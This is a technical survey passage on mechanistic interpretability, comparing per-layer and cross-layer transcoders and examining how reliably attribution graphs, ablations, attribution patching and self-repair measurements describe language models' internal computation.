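The two kinds of transcoder differ most clearly on a text that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence, the model predicts "sell". Lange and colleagues found two groups of late features behind this prediction in the per-layer graph. One promotes forms of the word "sell", such as "sold" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together they raise the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%.

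The verb-list features aren't specific to licences. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them negatively on the MIT licence changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, the same steering shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

The cross-layer graph also contains a "say sell" feature and one active on exactly the commas in this list. But their inputs come mainly from features in layers 0 and 1 that either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. Lange and colleagues found nothing in the cross-layer graph corresponding to the verb-list features. The per-layer graph suggests that the model applies general grammar and adds a small memorised correction, while the cross-layer graph suggests that it looks up the whole answer.

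The verb-list features are also active outside licences, so the cross-layer transcoder seems to have missed something general. If they were active only in licences, feature absorption could explain why the transcoder has no separate feature for them. One reader objected that this may be a single missing feature rather than a systematic fault, and so far there is only one case study of this kind.

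The steering results don't settle which graph is right about the licence. The verb-list features write in a direction that promotes present-tense verbs, so pushing against that direction should favour "selling" whether or not the model normally relies on it here. Setting the features to zero on the original licence and measuring the probability of "sell" would be a better test. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table, in which case the intermediate step is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

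### Amplification chains

Merging steps across layers is also the main advantage of cross-layer transcoders. Models often strengthen a feature over several layers, and per-layer transcoders represent this as a chain of nearly identical features that activate one another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in the per-layer graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. In the graphs they compare, the average path length is 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

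Shorter chains are easier to read, and one missing feature is less likely to stop a researcher from tracing a path further. But merging can hide interactions between features. In the per-layer graph for the same example, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the original model to the extent that the exchange happens there.

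Lange and colleagues suggest distinguishing a harmless merger from a skipped step by blocking the second layer from reading the first layer's output. If two layers each read the input and independently add 1 to the same direction, the total is 2 with or without the block. The Boolean network can't compute the answer when the second layer is blocked in this way.

A true amplification chain would also fail this test, because each feature in the chain depends on the one before. Strictly speaking, merging the chain misdescribes the model too. The error is usually smaller, since the skipped steps all represent the same concept, but it matters if a researcher wants to predict the effect of interrupting the chain halfway.

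### Error nodes

A replacement model can also lose a step because its dictionary fails to reconstruct part of an MLP layer's output. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionaries had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% for their 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues report 27% to 32% of the variance unexplained, depending on the method.

The error terms that fill this gap in the local replacement model appear in the graph as error nodes. These nodes have edges to later features but none from earlier ones, because each is a fixed vector. The original model computed that vector from its earlier state, but the graph doesn't include that computation, so tracing stops at the error node.

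Error nodes sometimes hide almost everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues studied a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, which the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers can't trace where the refusal features got their input. This is expected, since the text is very unlike the dictionary's training data, but unusual prompts like this are often the ones researchers most want to understand.

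Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph leaves to error nodes. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that can be traced back to the tokens of the prompt. For one prompt they give these scores:

| Replacement model | Completeness | Replacement score |
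|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so most of the difference in replacement scores may come from path length. If 80% of the influence survives each step, about 60% survives 2.3 steps, and if 78% survives each step, about 40% survives 3.7 steps. These results are close to the reported scores, but the path lengths seem to come from a different prompt, so this is only a rough check. It suggests that a high replacement score is poor evidence of faithfulness, because wrongly skipping steps would raise a replacement model's score.

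An informal study, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, examined what the errors contain, using autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and sentences in which the verb has to agree with a distant subject. It scored preference for the correct verb on a scale where 1 is the full model's preference and 0 is the preference left after replacing every node with its average. Replacing the errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers lowered the score to 0.13. With the errors still replaced, restoring about 25 features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised the score to between 0.8 and 0.9.

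The errors therefore seem to matter mainly because a small group of later features depends on them. Restoring only the most important of these features, a "plural subject" feature in layer 18, had no effect. The errors may contain partly computed features that the model builds up over several layers, ordinary features that the dictionaries missed, or older mechanisms that the model still partly uses. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities, but they show that the errors can hide important intermediate steps.

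### Training transcoders to be more faithful

Because matching outputs isn't enough, Olah suggests also training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian, which records how much each output changes with each input. In the absolute-value layer, each output responds only to its own input. The memorising feature makes the first three outputs respond to one another's inputs, so the transcoder's Jacobian is clearly wrong even where its outputs are right. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed the memorising feature, though the ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

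Olah presents this as a preliminary result with known weaknesses. A transcoder could learn barely active features with large weights, which would correct the slopes without making the mechanism more faithful. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will include small responses from those other things, which a good transcoder should leave out.

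The Jacobians of existing transcoders are far from matching those of the MLPs they replace. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and its per-layer transcoder. Features that closely copied a single neuron accounted for nearly all of this similarity, while the other features alone reached only about 0.05. However, in late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons gave a match similar to the transcoder's or slightly better. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from using so few units at a time, regardless of which units they are.

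Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at two cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in its own layer, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They see this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers wouldn't closely match a single neuron, so the correlation is consistent with both faithful and unfaithful connections.

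Another approach tests whether each replacement layer works on its own. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains sparse adapters to imitate the MLP layers of the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, then swaps only some of them into the model. When the adapters were trained without an extra loss term called a bridging loss, swapping in only some of them made the model's predictions much worse, even though the error in its internal states stayed low. Partial swapping is a useful check for layers that rely on one another's mistakes. It wouldn't catch the shortcut in the Boolean network, because the cross-layer transcoder there reproduces both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs.

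A simpler option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of layer pairs that need write directions from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. Lange and colleagues suggested this but hadn't tested it, and they pointed out that a transcoder could still skip steps within the five layers. The Boolean network has only two layers, so the limit wouldn't have prevented its shortcut.

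## How well attribution edges predict the effects of ablation

To test whether an edge describes the original model, researchers have to change the original model and measure what happens. *DifFRACT* points out that the graph came from the local replacement model, so any experiment on that replacement model agrees with the graph by definition.

### Testing a single edge

A basic test of the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has five steps.

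1. Choose the pair before seeing any ablation results. A good sample includes pairs with small edges, because testing only the largest ones can't reveal connections that the graph missed.
2. Predict the change. Multiplying the source's activation by $M$ should change the target's pre-activation by $(M-1)A_{s\to t}$. Setting the source to zero should therefore lower it by $A_{s\to t}$, and reversing the source's sign ($M=-1$) should lower it by twice as much.
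3. Run the original model on the same prompt, adding $(M-1)\,a_s d_s$ to the output of the MLP layer that the source writes to.
4. Measure the target and the model's output. The target isn't a component of the original model, so the experimenter applies its read direction to the changed residual stream. Recording the pre-activation as well as the activation prevents the target's threshold from hiding a change.
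5. Repeat the test with control features that are about as active as the source, and write vectors of similar length at the same position, but have no edge to the target.

The controls matter because any large change to the residual stream can disturb later features. If ablating the source lowers the target by 3, but ablating a typical control lowers it by 2.5, most of the drop isn't due to the edge.

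The same procedure can test a missing edge. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph from Ameisen and colleagues has two parallel paths to "basketball", one from features for Jordan and one from features for sport. Ablating either group of features had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a much smaller effect on the other group, as expected for parallel paths.

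### One route or every route

Ablating a source changes everything downstream of it, while an attribution edge describes only the direct connection between the source and its target. Path patching tests one route at a time by removing the source's contribution only from what the target receives along that route, while the rest of the model receives its normal input.

In the earlier example of a source that also excites a brake on its target, the edge was 3, but ablating the source lowered the target by only 1. Path patching the direct route would lower the target by 3, and path patching the route through the brake would raise it by 2. Someone who compared the edge of 3 with the ablation effect of 1 might wrongly reject a correct edge.

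Path patching a direct edge through the residual stream nearly repeats the calculation of the edge, so the method is more useful for routes through the original model's MLPs or attention. Kamath and colleagues ran a similar test in their "Aunt Sally" experiment, where they changed only the inputs to certain heads' QK circuits.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia et al., 2026) describes ACDC, an automated search that removes connections between model components one at a time. A connection stays out if the model's score on a task remains within a set tolerance. Each candidate connection requires a forward pass, and an attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so testing them all can take a lot of compute.

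### Patching features that write to several layers

Cross-layer features are harder to ablate because subtracting their output at every layer can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 to the output of layer 2 and 1 to that of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 produces its 1 only because it reads the 1 from layer 2. Removing the feature should take away 2 in total. If the experimenter subtracts 1 at layer 2 and lets the model continue, layer 3 no longer produces its 1. Subtracting another 1 at layer 3 brings the total loss to 3.

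Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the changed MLP outputs for the whole range in advance, and hold them at those values. The model runs normally after the range. In the example, this removes exactly 2.

The drawback is that MLPs inside the range can't respond to the change. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features promote "DAG" mostly through other features in layers 13 and above. A patch that extends well beyond layer 13 overwrites the layers where those effects would occur. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the patch's effect on the answer to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range grew.

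Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond. The experimenter changes the source, recalculates the features in the next layer, and repeats the recalculation for each layer to the end of the range. This captures the later effects, but only as the transcoder computes them, and errors can build up because each step converts the model's state into features and back. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges because it changes less at once.

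Two experimental choices make the results of individual case studies look stronger. For each group of features, the acronym experiments used the range of layers that suppressed the answer most. They also usually reversed the features' signs instead of setting them to zero, because zeroing often had too little effect on the output. Reversing the single "say _A" feature still had only a minor effect, so the experiments also tried multiplying its activation by −5, which would have three times the effect of reversal under a linear prediction. These experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its normal size.

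Because they hold attention patterns fixed, these experiments also leave any effect on where heads attend untested.

### What the correlation of 0.72 measures

The case studies involve features that the researchers chose because they looked important. The correlation of 0.72 comes from a broader test, in which Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. For a feature that reads from layer $i$, they used constrained patching from layer $i$ to layer $i+2$, a range they call arbitrary. They recorded how much each later feature's activation changed as a share of its original value, ignoring the sign. The 0.72 is the average Spearman rank correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores.

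An influence score isn't an edge. To calculate it, they take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $\bar A$ is the resulting table of edges, the influence scores are

$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \cdots.$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. The 0.72 therefore measures how well the sum over all paths ranks the effects. Single edges could rank them more or less accurately.

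Ignoring signs also loses information. Suppose a source contributes 3 directly to a target, a middle feature contributes 2 and everything else contributes 3. If the middle feature gets all its input from the source, the source's influence is $3/8 + 2/8 = 0.625$. Ablating the source removes 5 of the target's 8 units, which is also 0.625. If the middle feature contributes −2 instead, the influence is still 0.625, but the ablation lowers the target only from 4 to 3, a relative change of 0.25.

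Even so, the scores were informative, since few pairs had high influence but no ablation effect, or low influence but a large effect. In a related test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence on the output predicted these changes better than direct edges did, and direct edges predicted them better than the feature's activation alone. Paths through other features evidently carry information about the original model.

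A third test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models and compared how their internal states responded in later layers. After one layer, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so the replacement model's response at this stage is probably about the right size but points in a somewhat different direction.

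The differences grew considerably in later layers. The direction became less accurate gradually, while the size of the response could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines. Their errors were smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster after several layers in the largest dictionaries. Long paths through a graph therefore need more testing than short ones but are harder to confirm.

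### Changing the answer to 36 + 59

The addition circuit allows a more concrete test because its graph separates the calculation into parts. For "calc: 36+59=", one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit of the sum and others estimate its size. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group of features and measured the later groups.

Reversing the features for either number's last digit suppressed the 6 + 9 lookup features and the later features for sums ending in 5 and 95. The features that estimated the sum as about 92 mostly didn't change. Reversing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes suppressed this estimate but didn't affect the last-digit path. This is good evidence for separate paths, because the graph correctly predicted which features would change and which wouldn't.

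The effects on the answer were less consistent. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a last digit of 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91.

That failure is evidence against the "adding a digit to itself" explanation more than against the graph. The graph shows that the last-digit features affect the last digit, and both interventions changed only that digit. It doesn't predict which digit the model will produce when one of these features is negative, which never happens normally. Suppressing the 6 + 9 lookup features themselves spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the model still represented the approximate size of the sum but not its last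 digit.

### Attribution patching

Since exact patching requires a new run for every component, researchers often estimate its results from gradients. Suppose a component has activation $a$ and the experimenter changes it by $\delta$. If $M$ is the measured output, such as the logit of the correct answer, the true effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

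Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, uses one backward pass to compute the gradient $\nabla_a M$ for every component, so it can screen a whole model quickly. An edge version multiplies the change in one component's output by the gradient at the input of a later component.

Attribution edges and attribution patching both multiply an activation by a slope, and both assume that a slope measured at one point holds for the whole change. An edge's slope is computed with every nonlinearity held fixed and only as far as the next feature, whereas attribution patching takes the gradient through the nonlinearities all the way to the output. The errors of attribution patching are therefore not measurements of the errors in attribution graphs.

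Saturation breaks this assumption. Suppose the output equals $a$ until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If $a$ is 3, the slope is 0, so attribution patching predicts that setting $a$ to zero will have no effect, but the output falls from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the slope at many points between the old activation and the new one. In this example, as the activation falls from 3 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first two thirds of the way and 1 for the last third. The average slope is 1/3, so the estimate is $1/3 \times (-3) = -1$, which is correct. With only ten evenly spaced points, three have activations below 1 and the estimate is −0.9.

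Cancellation causes a different error. Suppose the gradient gives a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95, for a total of +0.05. If the direct estimate is correct but the true indirect effect is −0.855, the indirect estimate is off by only about a tenth, but the true total is +0.145, nearly three times the estimated total. A component with two large opposing effects can therefore look unimportant.

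AtP*, a 2024 revision of attribution patching, targets both problems. It recalculates the attention weights exactly when the experimenter patches a query or key. It also repeats the backward pass with parts of the gradient removed, so that opposing effects don't always cancel.

*RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. The version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) halves the gradient through a gated MLP's product, which makes predictions more accurate for some sources and less accurate for others. Suppose a gate of 2 multiplies a value of 3, giving 6. If one source supplies both, removing it lowers the output by 6, but the ordinary gradient predicts 12, so halving gives the correct answer. If the source supplies only the gate, the ordinary gradient correctly predicts 6 and the halved one predicts 3.

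### How accurate the estimates are

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching on 14 combinations of models and tasks. It focused on the five components with the largest true effects, where the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects.

They traced most of it to how the rest of the network responds to a change. Correcting for the curvature of the patched neuron alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Their method instead measures the curvature of the whole path to the output:

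$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. An extra backward pass supplies this term without calculating all of $H$. For large changes, they split $\delta$ into several smaller steps and correct each one.

The table shows some of the results. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In the factual task, it has to complete a statement of fact.

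| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

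In GPT-2, these errors could change which parts a circuit included. One attention head known to detect repeated tokens had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction moved the head up to 12th, high enough to be included in the 20-head circuit.

In theory, integrated gradients gives the exact effect of changing one component if it uses enough points. But in the factual results for Gemma, it leaves an error of about 41%, as does the five-step correction. On Pythia's name task, using 35 points instead of 10 didn't reduce the error. Since the two methods leave about the same error in Gemma, curvature between the start and end points is unlikely to be the main cause. The exact and estimated experiments may not have changed quite the same thing, or numerical precision may have been a problem. Some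 of the reported error may therefore not come from the linear approximation.

Zhang and Wang also tried to predict which estimates were unreliable from the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. These included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The cut-off is useful for choosing which components to patch exactly, but not for ruling components in or out of a circuit.

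The accuracy also depends heavily on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in models that control robots. The estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Close agreement in one model is therefore little reason to skip checking the estimates in another.

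### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Exact patching can be useful even when it covers only some components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors in attribution patching's estimates have the same sign for many components on a prompt. They measured a small sample of components exactly, added the sample's median error to all the unchecked estimates, and used their remaining exact measurements to check the largest estimates.

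Correcting the estimates with a sample of 256 exact measurements per layer lowered the average error for Gemma 2 9B's neurons by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only those with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Correcting the other components by the median error of the largest ones made the result worse in eight of nine settings.

Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues measured attention heads on some factual prompts and used the errors to correct each head's average estimated effect on new ones. This reduced the error in these averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. But on the name task, the same method raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured heads mainly on prompts with large estimated effects, where the errors probably weren't typical.

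One suggested next step is to try the method on sparse features. Attribution graphs would be a natural place to start, since exact tests of a few edges might reveal a bias shared by the rest. But edges into different targets may have different errors, so one correction might not work for a whole graph.

### What a gradient score counts as causal

Even an accurate estimate of a feature's effect doesn't show that the feature is a real unit of the model's computation. Sarkar and Deka (2026) demonstrated this partly by accident in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, where they counted the features that influence Gemma 2 2B's output. They studied autoencoders of different sizes at layer 12 and scored each feature by the average size of its activation multiplied by the gradient of a measure of change in the output.

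They called a feature causal if its score passed a threshold. In the smallest autoencoder, with 16,384 features, they set this threshold so that the top 2% (328 features) passed. They kept the same threshold for larger autoencoders. The autoencoder with 1,048,576 features had 15.6 times as many features that were ever active on ordinary text as the smallest one, but only 4.35 times as many causal features.

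Replacing the autoencoder's read directions with random ones, while keeping its write directions, raised the number of causal features from 328 to 3,040. Random read directions can't have made the features more meaningful, but they made almost all of them active, and many then passed the threshold because their write directions still affected the output.

The gradient may be right about all of these features. Adding or removing a vector along an influential direction changes the output, so exact patching could give the random features high scores too. Neither method can establish from the output alone that the original model detects whatever the feature's read direction detects. A large effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that an attribution edge's source has the right label, or that the model computes the source as a separate unit.

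Sarkar and Deka also built a toy model with 500 features in 64 dimensions, of which 50 affected the output. They trained autoencoders on it and checked whether the high-scoring features pointed in the 50 true directions. None did in any of 24 runs, even when a cosine of 0.3 counted as a match.

Finding no matches at all doesn't tell us how often gradient scores find the right directions. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a cosine above 0.3 slightly less than 1% of the time, so if a run had selected just 50 features pointing in random directions, about a third of the true directions would have matched at least one of them by chance. The lack of matches therefore suggests that very few features passed the threshold, or that something else went wrong in the experiment.

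In a random sample of 1,000 features, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.838 with exact activation patching, rising above 0.95 among the top 5%. Their correlation with the effect of setting features to zero was only 0.36, and with the effect of setting them to their averages, 0.19. The 0.36 is surprising because activation times gradient is the linear estimate of the effect of setting a feature to zero. However, its reported p-value implies a sample of only about 50 features, so the true correlation could be quite different.

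Sarkar and Deka also checked their scores against a known circuit of 56 features for subject–verb agreement in a small Pythia model. The top 5% of scores on prompts for that task included 55 of them (98%), but on general text the scores recovered only 4% of the circuit. The 98% recovery is less independent than it seems, because the original work also used attribution patching to find the circuit. A feature's score describes its effect on the texts used to measure it, so a low score on general text doesn't show that the feature is unimportant for the task.

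## When patching gives the wrong answer

When an attribution edge and an exact patch disagree, the patch can mislead even though it runs the original model. It measures how the model behaves after a change, which may also alter how other components behave. A feature can supply the answer in the intact model even if the model would give the same answer without it.

### Two sources that each look unnecessary

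Suppose sources A and B can each supply a signal of 1, and a later component adds the two signals and caps the total at 1. Both sources might always be active, or B might be a backup that is active only when A's signal is missing.

| Ablated | Output in both cases | Sum before the cap if both are always active | Sum before the cap if B is a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
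| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either source alone leaves the output unchanged, so neither seems necessary, but removing both destroys the signal. If both are always active, the experimenter can detect A's contribution by measuring the sum before the cap. If B is a backup that turns on only when A is removed, the sum stays at 1, so the experimenter also has to hold B at its original value of 0 while removing A. The sum then falls from 1 to 0. In both cases A's edge to the sum is 1, which correctly describes the intact model.

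### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top prediction, with the final normalisation denominator held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt.

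For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is surprising because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can't explain them because the developers trained this model without it.

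These ablations removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the correct token's logit falls by only 0.2, they count the self-repair as 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, ablating a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit. An ablation result therefore can't be converted into a head's contribution by a fixed factor.

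Self-repair occurred even for heads in Pythia's last layer, which have no later heads or MLPs to compensate for them. This happens because removing a head usually shrinks the denominator in the final normalisation, which scales up the rest of the residual stream. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest of the stream by 2%. The logit becomes $(15 - 0.5) \times 1.02 = 14.79$, a drop of 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as a rough guide.

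Other self-repair comes from neurons that oppose the head in the intact model, like the brake in the earlier example, and oppose it less after the ablation. An attribution graph can already show this opposition as a negative path. A few neurons often accounted for much of this self-repair on a given token, but the neurons varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

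### Backups and counterweights

Compensation that begins only after an ablation is harder to predict, because the intact model's graph doesn't show it. The best-known example is in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help copy the correct name, and earlier work identified eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing the three main heads lowers the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

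Gong and colleagues prove that activation, gradient and ablation effect, measured only in the intact model, cannot always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method ablates each head twice, once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, its success rate fell to about 40%.

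The original researchers also identified the backups by removing the main heads, which explains part of this success. In a more convincing test, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but kept the heads their method had selected frozen at their original outputs. The model's preference for the correct name fell sharply.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually opposition that was already there. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons' activations in steps towards their values on a matched statement with the opposite answer. They labelled each step with a number $\lambda$, which is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at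 the matched statement's value. They then fitted a straight line, $c + \gamma\lambda$, to the contribution of each later direction (a neuron or a similar unit).

Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well, which suggests that these directions respond in proportion to the signal rather than only when it fails.

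A backup head that looks dormant can also respond linearly. A head with $c = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$ contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 at the halfway point, but it follows the same rule throughout. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted a line, all with negative slopes. However, the main experiments cover only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere.

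Their results also partly support using aligned directions. The magnitude of $\gamma$ tended to be larger when a later direction's read weights aligned more closely with the main neurons' write directions (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82). Alignment could therefore help researchers decide which components to check for compensation, but it doesn't show whether a component will oppose the signal or pass it on.

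Opposition between components also seems to be common in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what consecutive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, these vectors tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating a feature in these models may therefore also remove part of the next layer's response to it. GPT-2 didn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

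### Patching a dormant pathway

Patching can also make a direction look important when the model doesn't use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem for subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation along one direction with the corresponding part from another prompt.

Suppose a component turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the rest of the model computes $2h_2 + h_3$. The output is always $x$, and $h_3$ supplies all of it. The rest of the model doesn't use $h_1$, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

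If we run the model with $x = 1$ and patch along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, using the activation for $x = 3$, the activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(2, 1, 1)$. The output is then $2 + 1 = 3$, the same as if the input had been 3. The model uses $h_3$ to carry $x$, but the experiment seems to show that it uses the patched direction. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would have no effect. The combined direction works only because it links $h_1$, which tracks the input, to $h_2$, which is normally inactive but can change the output.

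One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers can't read, then patch again. In the example, this leaves only $h_2$, and the effect disappears.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an "interpretability illusion" and reported examples from IOI and factual recall. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to the term in a reply, arguing that some good explanations also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples from real models resulted from how the directions were trained and evaluated. Ahmad and colleagues still describe the claim as contested. The example's arithmetic is not in doubt, so the practical question is how often researchers find such directions in real models.

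Ablating a dictionary feature can indicate a contribution that the MLP never made. Suppose an MLP outputs $(1, 0)$, and its transcoder represents this as a feature that writes $(1, 1)$ plus an error term of $(0, -1)$. A later feature reads only the second coordinate, where the MLP wrote nothing. Subtracting the transcoder feature's output leaves $(0, -1)$, which lowers the later feature's pre-activation by 1. The edge between the two features is also 1, so the ablation appears to confirm it. Agreement between edge and ablation is therefore weaker evidence of a real contribution when the error terms are large.

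### Zero, mean and resampled values

The choice of replacement value can also change which component looks most important. Suppose component C adds 5 to the output on every prompt, while component D adds 2 on this prompt and 0 on average. Setting each to zero ranks C first, with an effect of 5 compared with 2. Replacing each with its average ranks D first, with an effect of 2 compared with 0, because C's contribution always equals its average.

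Zero isn't always a neutral value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement pushes it past its value on the false one, to $\lambda = -2$ on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. On the false statement, the same ablation moves it further from its value on the true one, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false. The average activation of 2 is neutral in both cases. A resampled activation could fall on either side of that average, depending on which prompt it came from.

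Zero ablation also tends to disturb normalisation more than mean or resampled ablation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The final normalisation denominator shrank on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resampled ablation. But McGrath and colleagues found that the results of resampled ablation varied considerably with the replacement prompt, so they used 15 replacements for each test.

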